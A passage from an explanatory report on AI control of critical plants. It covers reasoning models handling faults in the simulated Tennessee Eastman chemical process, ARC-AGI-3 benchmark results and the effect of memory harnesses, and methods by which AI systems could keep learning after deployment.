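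This is weak evidence about AI. In the original version of the game, every operator could choose from the full range, so the "AI" operators are the standard ones, and the main finding is that limits on sudden changes keep the grid stable. Tapia and colleagues also gave operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best option, and none caused the same decline. They could not fully reproduce the original game's results, and their model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures. RAND also says in its popular account that operators without AI struggled to understand the others' moves, but the simulated operators do not try to understand each other.

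Spain provides firmer evidence that automated equipment can create conditions its designers did not plan for. The expert panel found that some generators with a fixed power factor changed their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. These were ordinary automatic responses to new output targets, with no AI involved. AI operators that learned from the grid would also change their behaviour over time, so a simulator that left them out would no longer match the grid on which a newly trained program had to work. Engineers could train many programs together in one simulator, but they would still have to guess how other companies' programs would behave.

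## Can a general reasoning model manage a situation it was not trained for?

Simulator training prepares a program only for the mechanisms someone built into the simulator. When people face a situation their experience doesn't cover, they can still reason from general knowledge. The fire commanders at the oil pumping station and the nuclear crews who used piping diagrams to trace a leak both did this. Reasoning models have a great deal of general knowledge, including some about chemical plants. If they can reason well enough from it, they may need less experience of each plant.

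Alhazmi put general reasoning models in charge of abnormal situations in the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that researchers also use to test fault diagnosis. He gave the models no training for the task and no worked examples. He describes earlier attempts to put a language model inside a control loop as small feasibility demonstrations. Alhazmi works for the chemical company SABIC but reports no funding for the study and no competing interests.

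### A plant with two controls switched off

The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the product. It has 41 measurements and 12 valves or other actuators. It shuts down automatically if the reactor's pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals or its temperature reaches 175 °C, or if the reactor, separator or stripper gets too full or too empty.

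Alhazmi used a control scheme that N. L. Ricker published in 1996. It combines basic feedback loops with composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, and override loops, which cut production when the plant nears a limit. Alhazmi switched off the trims and overrides and called the basic loops the baseline. The reasoning model could switch the trims and overrides back on during a run, but not off again.

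Alhazmi wrote 13 scenarios. In five of them, the basic loops can handle the disturbance, so the right response is to do nothing. In another five, which he calls safety-gap scenarios, the basic loops let the reactor pressure rise until the plant trips. The last three are orders to change the product grade, which the basic loops cannot follow. He ran each scenario three times with different random noise in the measurements, for a total of 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours each.

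An episode counted as a success if the plant was still running within its limits at the end. An orderly shutdown counted as a failure, as did a trip. Ricker's full scheme succeeded in all 39 episodes, so none of the situations required a shutdown.

### What the model could see and do

The software called the model whenever a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. Calls were at least 15 minutes apart, with a maximum of 12 per episode. Each time, the software gave the model a summary calculated from the sensor readings. For every hard limit, the summary included how far the plant was from the limit and how long it would take to reach it on its current trend. For example, if the pressure is 2,850 kilopascals and rising by 50 an hour, the plant has three hours before it trips.

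The summary also listed active alarms, recent trends and valves that were already fully open or fully closed, and forecast what would happen if nobody acted. It flagged inconsistent readings, such as more material entering a vessel than the outflow and the change in level could account for. Such a mismatch is one of the few signs of an unforeseen event that software can look for without knowing the cause.

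The model replied with one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It could change one of nine setpoints, switch on the trims or the overrides, or start one of four prepared procedures, such as cutting production by 25 percent in stages. It could also do nothing or order a shutdown, but it could not move a valve directly.

Before choosing an action, the model could try it in a forward simulation of the plant. The simulation started from an estimate of the plant's current state and used the normal equations. It had no information about the real disturbance, so it held any inferred disturbance constant.

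A separate program, the validator, then checked the choice. It rejected changes that were too large, too frequent or outside the permitted range. For setpoint changes and for switching on the trims or overrides, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected the action if only the run with the action tripped, if that run tripped noticeably sooner, or if the action reduced a safety margin too much. The model could revise a rejected action once.

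### One episode from alarm to recovery

In the simplest safety-gap scenario, the mix of reactants entering the plant changes, so the reactor feed drifts from its normal composition and the pressure rises. In one run, the pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours, and the software invoked Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

The model tested the composition trims in the forward simulation, diagnosed an upset in the feed composition, and proposed switching the trims on. The validator accepted the proposal, and the action took effect three minutes after the alarm, a delay Alhazmi had built in. The model later cut production and lowered the pressure on the plant further by adjusting the reactor level.

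In this scenario, the plant trips after about six hours with the basic loops alone. With the model in charge, the feed composition returned to normal and the plant ran for the full 48 hours. The model was more cautious than Ricker's full scheme. Over the 15 safety-gap episodes, it ran one of the reactant feeds about 19 percent lower, which reduces production in exchange for a slightly wider margin.

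### Thirty-nine out of thirty-nine

Alhazmi repeated the test with less reasoning by the same model, and with two cheaper models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Controller | Episodes within limits | Trips | Cause identified | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops only | 24 of 39 | 15 | – | – |
| Ricker's full scheme | 39 of 39 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 of 39 | 0 | 33 of 39 | $2.32 |
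| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 of 39 | 1 | 32 of 39 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 2 | 30 of 39 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 0 | 29 of 39 | $0.07 |

At high effort, Sonnet 5 identified the cause in all 15 safety-gap episodes. It also kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes when Alhazmi removed the six-hour simulation check, and again when he removed the validator altogether. In the original runs, the validator had refused only three of the model's proposals, all at or just over a fixed limit. The model therefore made the good decisions itself, although it still had to choose from the same menu.

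The 39 episodes cover only 13 scenarios, and repeats of a scenario differ only in measurement noise. Four of the five safety-gap scenarios also involve the same imbalance of reactants, at different severities or with another disturbance. If all 39 episodes were independent, a perfect record would support a failure rate below about 7 percent. If each scenario is counted only once, that limit rises to about 21 percent, and it applies only to situations like these.

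### The three trips

The four model configurations ran 156 episodes in total, three of which ended in a trip. In the first, Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed a reactant imbalance, made worse by high production, as a sticking valve. It switched on the overrides and kept adjusting setpoints, but the imbalance remained and the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, with the same noise, the model identified the right cause and switched on the trims. It also predicted that this would disturb the vessel levels, so it cut production in stages. This pair of runs illustrates how more reasoning can help, but one pair is not enough to estimate how often it does.

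GLM-5.2 caused the second trip in a scenario where it only had to wait. The feed composition was varying at random, which the basic control loops could handle. The model diagnosed several faults at once, cut production, switched on both sets of controls and moved several setpoints. These actions upset the vessel levels, and the stripper level fell too low after 16.5 hours.

In the third case, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed the composition problem and switched on the trims. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened, and overfilled the stripper by correcting for it. Roth and colleagues noted that human crews tend to do the opposite and hold on to their first diagnosis too long. A second opinion may help in both cases, but a model should also have a good reason before it abandons an explanation that is working.

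The validator had approved every action that led to these trips. It judged one action at a time, while the trouble built up over many hours through a series of moves that each looked acceptable. The forward simulation also predicted that some harmful actions would be safe, because it had no knowledge of the true disturbance. Since the model and the validator relied on the same simulation, an error in it could mislead both. (How far such checks can protect a plant in general is a question for the discussion of handover.)

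The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no intervention, and one of those interventions tripped the plant. At a rate of one trip in 60, a plant with one harmless disturbance a week would shut down needlessly about once a year. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single trip, but real operators deal with far more harmless disturbances than dangerous ones.

None of the models ordered a shutdown, even in the three episodes that ended in a trip. Because every scenario was recoverable, the study cannot show whether a reasoning model would order a shutdown when recovery is impossible.

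### How much of the success was due to reasoning?

Alhazmi compared the models with a fixed table of rules, such as cutting production when the pressure is critical and switching on the standing protections when an alarm persists. The table, which he based on general alarm-handling practice and did not tune to the scenarios, also kept the plant within its limits. This did not require a reasoning model, because the remedy for every dangerous scenario was already installed but switched off.

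Alhazmi acknowledges that his scenarios leave out situations for which no component or procedure exists, and that these would be a harder test. This is the most serious limit on what the study can show about unforeseen events. At Fukushima Daini, the staff had no cooling system ready to switch on and had to assemble one.

The rule table did much worse than the model at diagnosis. It found the cause in only 2 of the 15 safety-gap episodes, while the model found it in all 15. This difference is the better evidence that reasoning contributed something. Maintenance workers can use a good diagnosis to work out what to repair, and it becomes essential when there is no ready-made remedy.

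The scoring was generous, though, because it counted an episode as correctly diagnosed if the model named an accepted cause on any of its calls, even if it later switched to another diagnosis. A program that picked one of the 12 labels at random on each of 12 calls would name any particular label at least once in about 65 percent of episodes. Accuracy was lower when Alhazmi counted only the final diagnosis. Still, the rule table scored low even under the generous scoring, so success wasn't automatic.

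The test also leaves open whether a model would recognise a new kind of fault, because such a fault would not be on the list of labels. The model could answer "unknown", but Alhazmi scored that as wrong in every scenario, which was reasonable for faults with known causes.

In the product-grade scenarios, the model's performance depended on what its summary included. The first version of the summary gave the target grade and the measured grade, but not the difference between them. When the order was to lower the grade and nothing else was wrong, Sonnet 5 did nothing in all three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the software reported the difference, the model corrected the grade in all nine episodes of this type.

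The model could have done that subtraction, but it acted only when given the result. Engineers can add a missing figure after seeing a failure in simulation, but they may not know which figure the model will need in an unforeseen event.

The plant may also not have been entirely new to the models. Researchers have published work on the Tennessee Eastman process for more than 30 years, including Ricker's control scheme, so the models' training text may well have covered it. Such knowledge is useful in a real plant too, but models would have much less of it about a refinery whose records are private. Alhazmi designed the system so that only the description of the plant has to change for a new process, but has not yet tested it on a second one.

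Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators, so the value of the operators' familiarity with a plant remains unmeasured. He also knows of no published measurement of how much performance such a system would lose on a real plant. At Torrance, a reasoning model would probably have known that slide valves erode and that vapour flows backwards when the pressure behind it is too low. It could have asked whether the valve still sealed, but it would have needed a measurement or a person to look to find out. Alhazmi's menu had no action for requesting an inspection, whereas some of the nuclear crews sent someone to look.

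### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Alhazmi's models had to recognise known kinds of trouble, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 test measures how well AI can work out a system whose rules nobody has explained. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test has 135 small games, most of which are kept private so that developers cannot train on them.

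The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo key, and can select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would need only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and simple physics.

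Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that an average tester would score about 48 percent on the public games.

Players score more for learning in fewer moves. The score for a completed level is

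S = (h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a good human player needed on first contact and a is the number the AI needed, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25 percent. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches the human on the first three levels and fails the others scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action.

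This penalises blind trial and error, which would be dangerous in a refinery but worked fairly well in an early version. The winner of a 2025 preview competition scored 12.58 percent with a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and then tried as many of them as it could.

When the Foundation released the full test in March 2026, the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the best score as 0.37 percent, from the first version of the results.) OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

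### The importance of remembering the game so far

Those scores come from a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness is the same for every developer and leaves the model to choose which notes to carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's earlier reasoning and summarise the history when it gets too long. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness.

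OpenAI had found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. The model had brief notes on its past moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings as fair if they are general features open to all customers and were not developed for the test.

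Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's memory features and its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness. So even in an unfamiliar game that lasts a few minutes, a model depends on accumulated experience, in this case of its own recent moves. It gets this through in-context learning, which means using information in its current input without changing its weights. This result doesn't show whether anything carries over to the next task.

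With the memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. It kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what to do in which order. In another setup, it could write programs. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for guards that moved. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. These notes and programs resemble the causal model that an operator needs.

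### Did developers train for the test?

A high score would be weaker evidence that a model could manage an unfamiliar plant if the model had practised on thousands of similar games. The Foundation thinks that models had such practice for its two earlier tests, by accident or design. In one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code correctly although nobody had given it the code. The Foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

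The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

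One puzzle set isn't enough to answer the question, and these results are for Opus 5, not Astra. But the pattern matters for critical systems, where familiar faults can also combine in new ways. Developers could train models on thousands of simulated plants in the same way. That would probably help, but it would make testing on combinations withheld from training even more important.

A plant may also need a model that works without an outside connection, for example if the control room loses its network. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the official competition, where systems run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. This score is not directly comparable with those from the other tests because the games and conditions differ.

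### A plant does not wait

Astra's results weaken the claim that AI cannot work out unfamiliar rules from a few trials. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Operators usually know the goal, which makes their task easier in one respect, but learning in a plant is much harder in most other respects.

A player who makes a wrong move in a game loses points but can undo the move or restart the level, while a wrong move in a plant may release a toxic gas or ruin a catalyst. Some actions also prevent later ones, such as draining a tank that the crew turns out to need.

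The games also don't change between moves, so a model has unlimited time to reason. Alhazmi's simulation allowed three minutes for each decision, but the model's real response time did not affect the simulated plant. In the episode described above, a trip would have come about three hours after the alarm. With at least 15 minutes between calls, the model could have acted about 12 times before the trip, whereas people need about 50 actions to complete one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game.

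Feedback in a plant is also slower and less clear. In a game, a move's result appears at once and is always the same in the same situation. In the Tennessee Eastman episodes, vessels reached their limits many hours into a run, after several actions whose effects overlapped. A model that learns from such a record can easily attribute the outcome to the wrong action, much as the engineers at the Queensland sugar mill misunderstood their flap for years.

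A reasoning model could avoid the danger by experimenting in a simulation, where it can undo anything, but an unforeseen mechanism will be missing from the simulation too. Astra's maze programs suggest that the model might compare the simulation with the plant and rewrite the simulation where they disagree. But several corrections may fit the same readings and predict different results for the next action, as with the two models of the reactor's cooling water. The reasoning model would still have to choose a safe action whose result could distinguish between the corrections.

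Researchers could test this on the Tennessee Eastman process by changing its equations, leaving the forward simulation unchanged, and omitting any component that solves the problem. The plant would keep running while the model reasoned, and an orderly shutdown would count as a success if nothing better was possible. Operators with years of practice on the simulated plant and engineers new to it should be tested on the same runs. Comparing the two groups would show how much experience helps, and comparing the model with both would show how much of that benefit reasoning can replace.

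## How could an AI system keep what it learns after deployment?

On its own, a model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one incident to the next. Continual learning means improving with experience after deployment without losing earlier knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether this is the main ability AI models lack compared with experienced people, and about how to provide it.

### Is this the main gap?

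The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that AI models' inability to keep what they learn limits their usefulness. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt and only written notes on what the last student did wrong. When he wrote essays with a model, it picked up his preferences during a session but lost them by the next. The coding program Claude Code summarises long sessions so that it can continue, but he found that it would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. The same could happen in a plant if a summary recorded a lowered setpoint but not the worn seal that made it necessary.

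The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that large inputs, short notes and detailed documentation will be enough for most purposes. People need long-term memory because they can hold only a few things in mind at once, whereas a model can take in several books. The essay attributes the poor results so far to models being bad at writing and using notes, and predicts that both skills will improve with training.

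Some AI lab leaders also expect a solution soon. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, agreed with Patel.

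Later that year, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, predicted that laboratories would release early versions of continual learning in 2026 but might need another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. Progress since then looks closer to his forecast than to Douglas's. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the researcher Khurram Javed gives two of Cursor's coding models as examples of continual learning. Cursor collects data from many users and updates the weights in batches. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in the same podcast that the weights of ordinary language models still never change during use. OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more encouraging, because they show how much a model can gain from a good record of its own recent moves.

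### Keeping a record outside the weights

Suppose the level gauge on tank 4 freezes one cold night and stays at 60 percent. An AI agent keeps filling the tank until an operator notices that much more liquid is flowing in than out. Developers have four main ways to help the agent retain this experience for the next cold night.

One way to keep what the system learns is to leave the full history in the model's input. This preserves details that nobody thought important at the time, but the space runs out quickly. If a plant has 41 measurements, like the Tennessee Eastman process, and software records each one once a minute in five tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads), the plant produces about 295,000 tokens a day. That would fill a million-token input in less than four days, and the record of a frozen gauge would be lost long before the next cold spell.

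The agent can also write a short note that stays in its input permanently, such as "Tank 4's level gauge can freeze, so compare it with the flows." A note like "Tank 4 gauge repaired" would be just as accurate but useless. Notes take up more of the input as they accumulate. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model with room for a million tokens that needs half of them for its current task. If it writes 1,000 tokens of notes per task and does ten tasks a day, it runs out of room after 50 days. The essay calls this a pessimistic case, since most notes could simply point to a longer document.

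With retrieval, the long documents stay in a database. Software converts each incident report into a list of numbers, so that reports on similar subjects have similar lists. It later converts a description of the current situation in the same way and gives the model the closest reports. A search for "tank 4 level" would easily find the report on the frozen gauge. But the agent has to search first, and it may see no reason to, because a frozen gauge shows a normal level. If a pressure sensor elsewhere in the plant freezes next time, its description may also have too little in common with the tank 4 report for the search to find it.

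A playbook turns the incident into a rule: if a tank's level reading stays constant while more flows in than out, stop filling and send someone to look. Software can check that condition on every tank once a minute, without relying on the model's memory. The rule has to allow for other causes, such as a leak, which can produce the same readings, so a rule to ignore the gauge would be dangerous.

Engineers can read, correct and delete all four kinds of record, and a newer model can use them too. Their main weakness is that they capture tacit knowledge poorly. The fire commander who could tell a safe spongy roof from an unsafe one could not have explained how in a note. Recordings of vibration or sound would preserve some of what such a person notices, but the model would still need the skill to interpret them.

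*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a model learning from its input probably recombines concepts it already has, while changing its weights could form new ones. This difference may matter less for operating a plant than for doing science. Even the xenon poisoning at Hanford required only a new fact about one substance, which physicists found using concepts they already had.

Developers could also train models to keep better records. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that a model write notes after each task. Fresh copies would then use the notes on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The model's reward would depend on how well the copies did, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. The essay presents this as an untested sketch.

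### Why new training erases old knowledge

The other way is to train the model on what happened, which changes its weights. This often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier knowledge when it is trained on something new, because the same weights store both.

A model with two weights can show the effect. It predicts the rise in a vessel's pressure as aF + bL, where F is an increase in feed and L is the size of a leak in a heat exchanger. Normally there is no leak, and one unit of extra feed raises the pressure by 2, so training gives a = 2 and leaves b at 0. Then a leak of one unit occurs together with one unit of extra feed, and the pressure rises by 4 instead of the predicted 2. Ordinary training corrects the error by raising both weights equally, since both inputs were 1.

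| Training | a | b | Prediction without leak | Prediction with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Then the incident | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Then the incident, with a protected | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Correct value | – | – | 2 | 4 |

The model now handles the leak but gets normal running wrong. The third row shows that some weights fit both, but nothing in ordinary training favoured them.

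Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

where L_new is the error on the new data, θ_i is the current value of a weight, θ_i* is its value after the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the protection. F_i is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the earlier predictions depended on that weight. In the example it is 1 for a and 0 for b, because no leak ever occurred in normal running. Changing b therefore costs nothing, and training arrives at the third row.

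This protection also slows necessary updates when the plant drifts. If wear causes extra feed to raise the pressure by 3 even without a leak, a should change. With λ = 9, training on one such reading moves a only from 2 to 2.1. The formula protects outdated knowledge as strongly as knowledge that is still valuable.

Developers can also mix old data into the new training, a method called replay. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes replay as effective but inefficient, because the amount of data to rehearse keeps growing. A single plant's records are small enough to replay, but the plant's owner usually would not have the enormous body of text that gave the model its general knowledge of chemistry in its original training.

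### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which is a problem even when forgetting old tasks is acceptable. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures and then classified 200 others. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

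The network reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, at every learning speed that Dohare and colleagues tried. Many of its units (the small elements that pass signals through the network) had stopped responding to almost anything, and others had become near copies of each other.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard algorithm learned to walk before the first change but did worse and worse afterwards. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed every time. A controller that kept learning in this way could therefore break down even if nothing in the plant had changed.

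The remedy of Dohare and colleagues, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces the least useful units. It estimates the usefulness u of each unit with the rule

u ← 0.99u + 0.01|h|Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights. A unit that sends only weak signals gets a low score. Its replacement starts with random incoming weights and with outgoing weights of zero, so at first it does not affect what the network does. In one experiment a layer of 512 units had about one replacement every 200 updates. The method kept networks learning through 5,000 of the picture tasks, and a simpler penalty on large weights also helped.

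Dohare and colleagues used small networks because repeating such long experiments on large language models would have cost too much. They also note that a network may not lose its ability to learn over a small number of tasks. The risk is therefore greater for a controller that updates every few minutes than for a model that trains on a few incidents a year.

Sutton, who co-wrote the study, now says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" as well. He would combine continual backpropagation with a separate learning speed for each weight, so that most weights would hardly change when a new example arrived. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop this method. Javed says developers could not add it to an existing model and would have to train a new one from the start, so the claim still needs to be tested at the scale of existing models.

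### Recent methods for changing the weights

Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by changing very few weights. They replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, where each token uses only a small number of slots. To teach the model a new fact, they scored the slots by how often the fact used them and how rarely ordinary text did, then trained only the top 500. A slot used by both the fact and ordinary text probably serves a general purpose such as grammar, so the method doesn't change it.

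Researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary training and by 71 percent with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. With sparse memory, which updates only a few hundred memory slots at a time, the score fell by 11 percent, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these memory layers to models that have already been trained and also reports little forgetting. These results are good for isolated facts, such as the type of motor in a pump, but a skill like judging whether a sensor reading makes sense may not fit into a few hundred slots.

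Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own study material. The model listed what followed from a passage and then trained on that list. The researchers rewarded it for lists that improved its later answers. The model originally answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly without seeing the passage. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5 percent. Training on the model's own list raised it to 39.7 percent, or 47.0 percent after the model had practiced writing lists. A plant that trained a model on its raw incident reports might therefore gain very little.

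With this method, the model still forgets, and its scores on earlier passages declined as it took in new ones. Testing one list took 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow for training but fast enough after an incident. A bigger obstacle is that each passage came with questions and known answers, whereas after an incident even the engineers may not know the answers.

Self-distillation uses a demonstration instead. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, run the same model in two roles. The teacher has a question x and an expert's demonstration c in its input, while the student has only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. In theory it minimises

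L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

where π_θ(·|x) gives the student's probabilities, π(·|x, c) gives the teacher's, and D_KL measures the difference between them. (In practice, the same measure with the two swapped worked best.)

On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42 percent of cases alone and all of them with a demonstration in its input, so the model with the demonstration could teach the model without it. This teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained to copy the demonstrations did, which should limit forgetting. With this method, one model learned three skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones, whereas training it to copy demonstrations damaged each skill as soon as training on the next began. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) still treats the near absence of forgetting as a claim,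 and three skills are far fewer than an operator learns over a career. The method suits plants well because experienced operators could supply the demonstrations, although nobody can demonstrate the right response to an event that has never happened.

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model predicts each next token of its input and adjusts weights based on its errors, so the weights come to store a compressed version of the text. Its response time does not grow with the length of the input. At 128,000 tokens, or about ten hours of the plant log described above, it was 2.7 times faster than a standard model. Compression may lose details that later matter, so an agent using this method should also keep the original log.

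Google's Titans design updates a separate memory module whenever the input is surprising, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* In a plant, a broken sensor is as surprising as a real emergency, so surprise alone is a poor way to decide what the system should remember. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google's later work on this approach probably just makes models "forget a little bit less". He thinks a system that learned as people do would also have to collect its own training data and work out which problem it was trying to solve.

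### Learning from a few ambiguous events

Most of these experiments gave the model true statements or correct demonstrations. A plant has few events to learn from, and someone first has to work out what each event means. Suppose 70 percent of minor upsets clear up without help, and an agent cuts the feed every time one occurs. Even if the cut does nothing, it will appear to work 70 percent of the time. The chance that it will appear to work three times in a row is 34 percent. To tell a useless action from one that raises the recovery rate to 90 percent, engineers would need about 60 upsets with the action and 60 without. A plant might take years to produce that many, and its managers would have to let the agent do nothing in half of them.

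The problem is worse when harm is delayed. Running a valve hard might save energy every day for six years and then lead to a leak like the one at Torrance. A system that learned from daily results would receive about 2,000 signals in favour of the practice before the first one against it.

A wrong lesson can also keep the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. If the agent concludes from the frozen gauge that tank 4's level readings are unreliable, it may disregard a correct warning next time. People make this mistake too, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with their rule about the pressuriser. Wrong lessons are easier to fix in notes, which an engineer can find and delete, than in the model's weights, where they are hard to locate and affect many predictions at once.

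A sensible approach would be to save a new lesson first as a note, with the raw readings and any rival explanations. Once an inspection or similar event had confirmed the lesson, developers could train it into a copy of the model and keep the old version. This is slower than learning on the spot, so during the emergency the agent would have to rely on the record in its input.

### One site or many

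Copies of a model can share experience much more easily than people can. If a certain fault occurs once in 30 years at an average plant, 300 plants will have about ten cases a year, and one shared model could learn from all of them. Patel considers this a great advantage of future AI. He cites AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could bring what they learn at work back to a central model. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to meet anything important that the others missed. In critical systems, those rare cases matter most, so pooling should stay valuable for longer.

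Pooling works best for what plants have in common, such as a valve design that erodes or a gauge that freezes. It helps little in finding out which valve is worn today, or which building at Fukushima Daini still had a live power panel. Patel himself thinks people underrate how much most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. Javed similarly complains that, with Cursor's method, a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else in the batch. Pooling could also spread one site's wrong lesson to 300 others, and the owners of competing refineries may not want to share their records.

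A shared model with separate notes for each site would avoid some of these problems. Each plant could also have its own weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that separate weights are inefficient for ordinary chatbots, because providers save money by serving many users with the same weights. A refinery whose shutdown can cost billions of dollars could afford its own.

Javed and Sutton's more general argument for local learning is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in. Sutton gives friction and wear in a robot's motors as examples of what simulated data will always represent inaccurately. When the interviewer objected that self-driving car companies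 had trained successfully in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators by hand, and that the agent should do this itself.

A plant is a smaller world than a city street because engineers built it to behave regularly and kept most surprises out. A fixed controller can do well for years within the design envelope. The hypothesis is more convincing about drift and outside changes, such as a new feedstock or the behaviour of other companies' generators. It supports continual learning, but such learning can only use what has already happened somewhere. The crew of the B Reactor had no earlier case of xenon poisoning to learn from, though operators of later reactors could plan for it.

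## Do AI agents improve with experience when this is measured?

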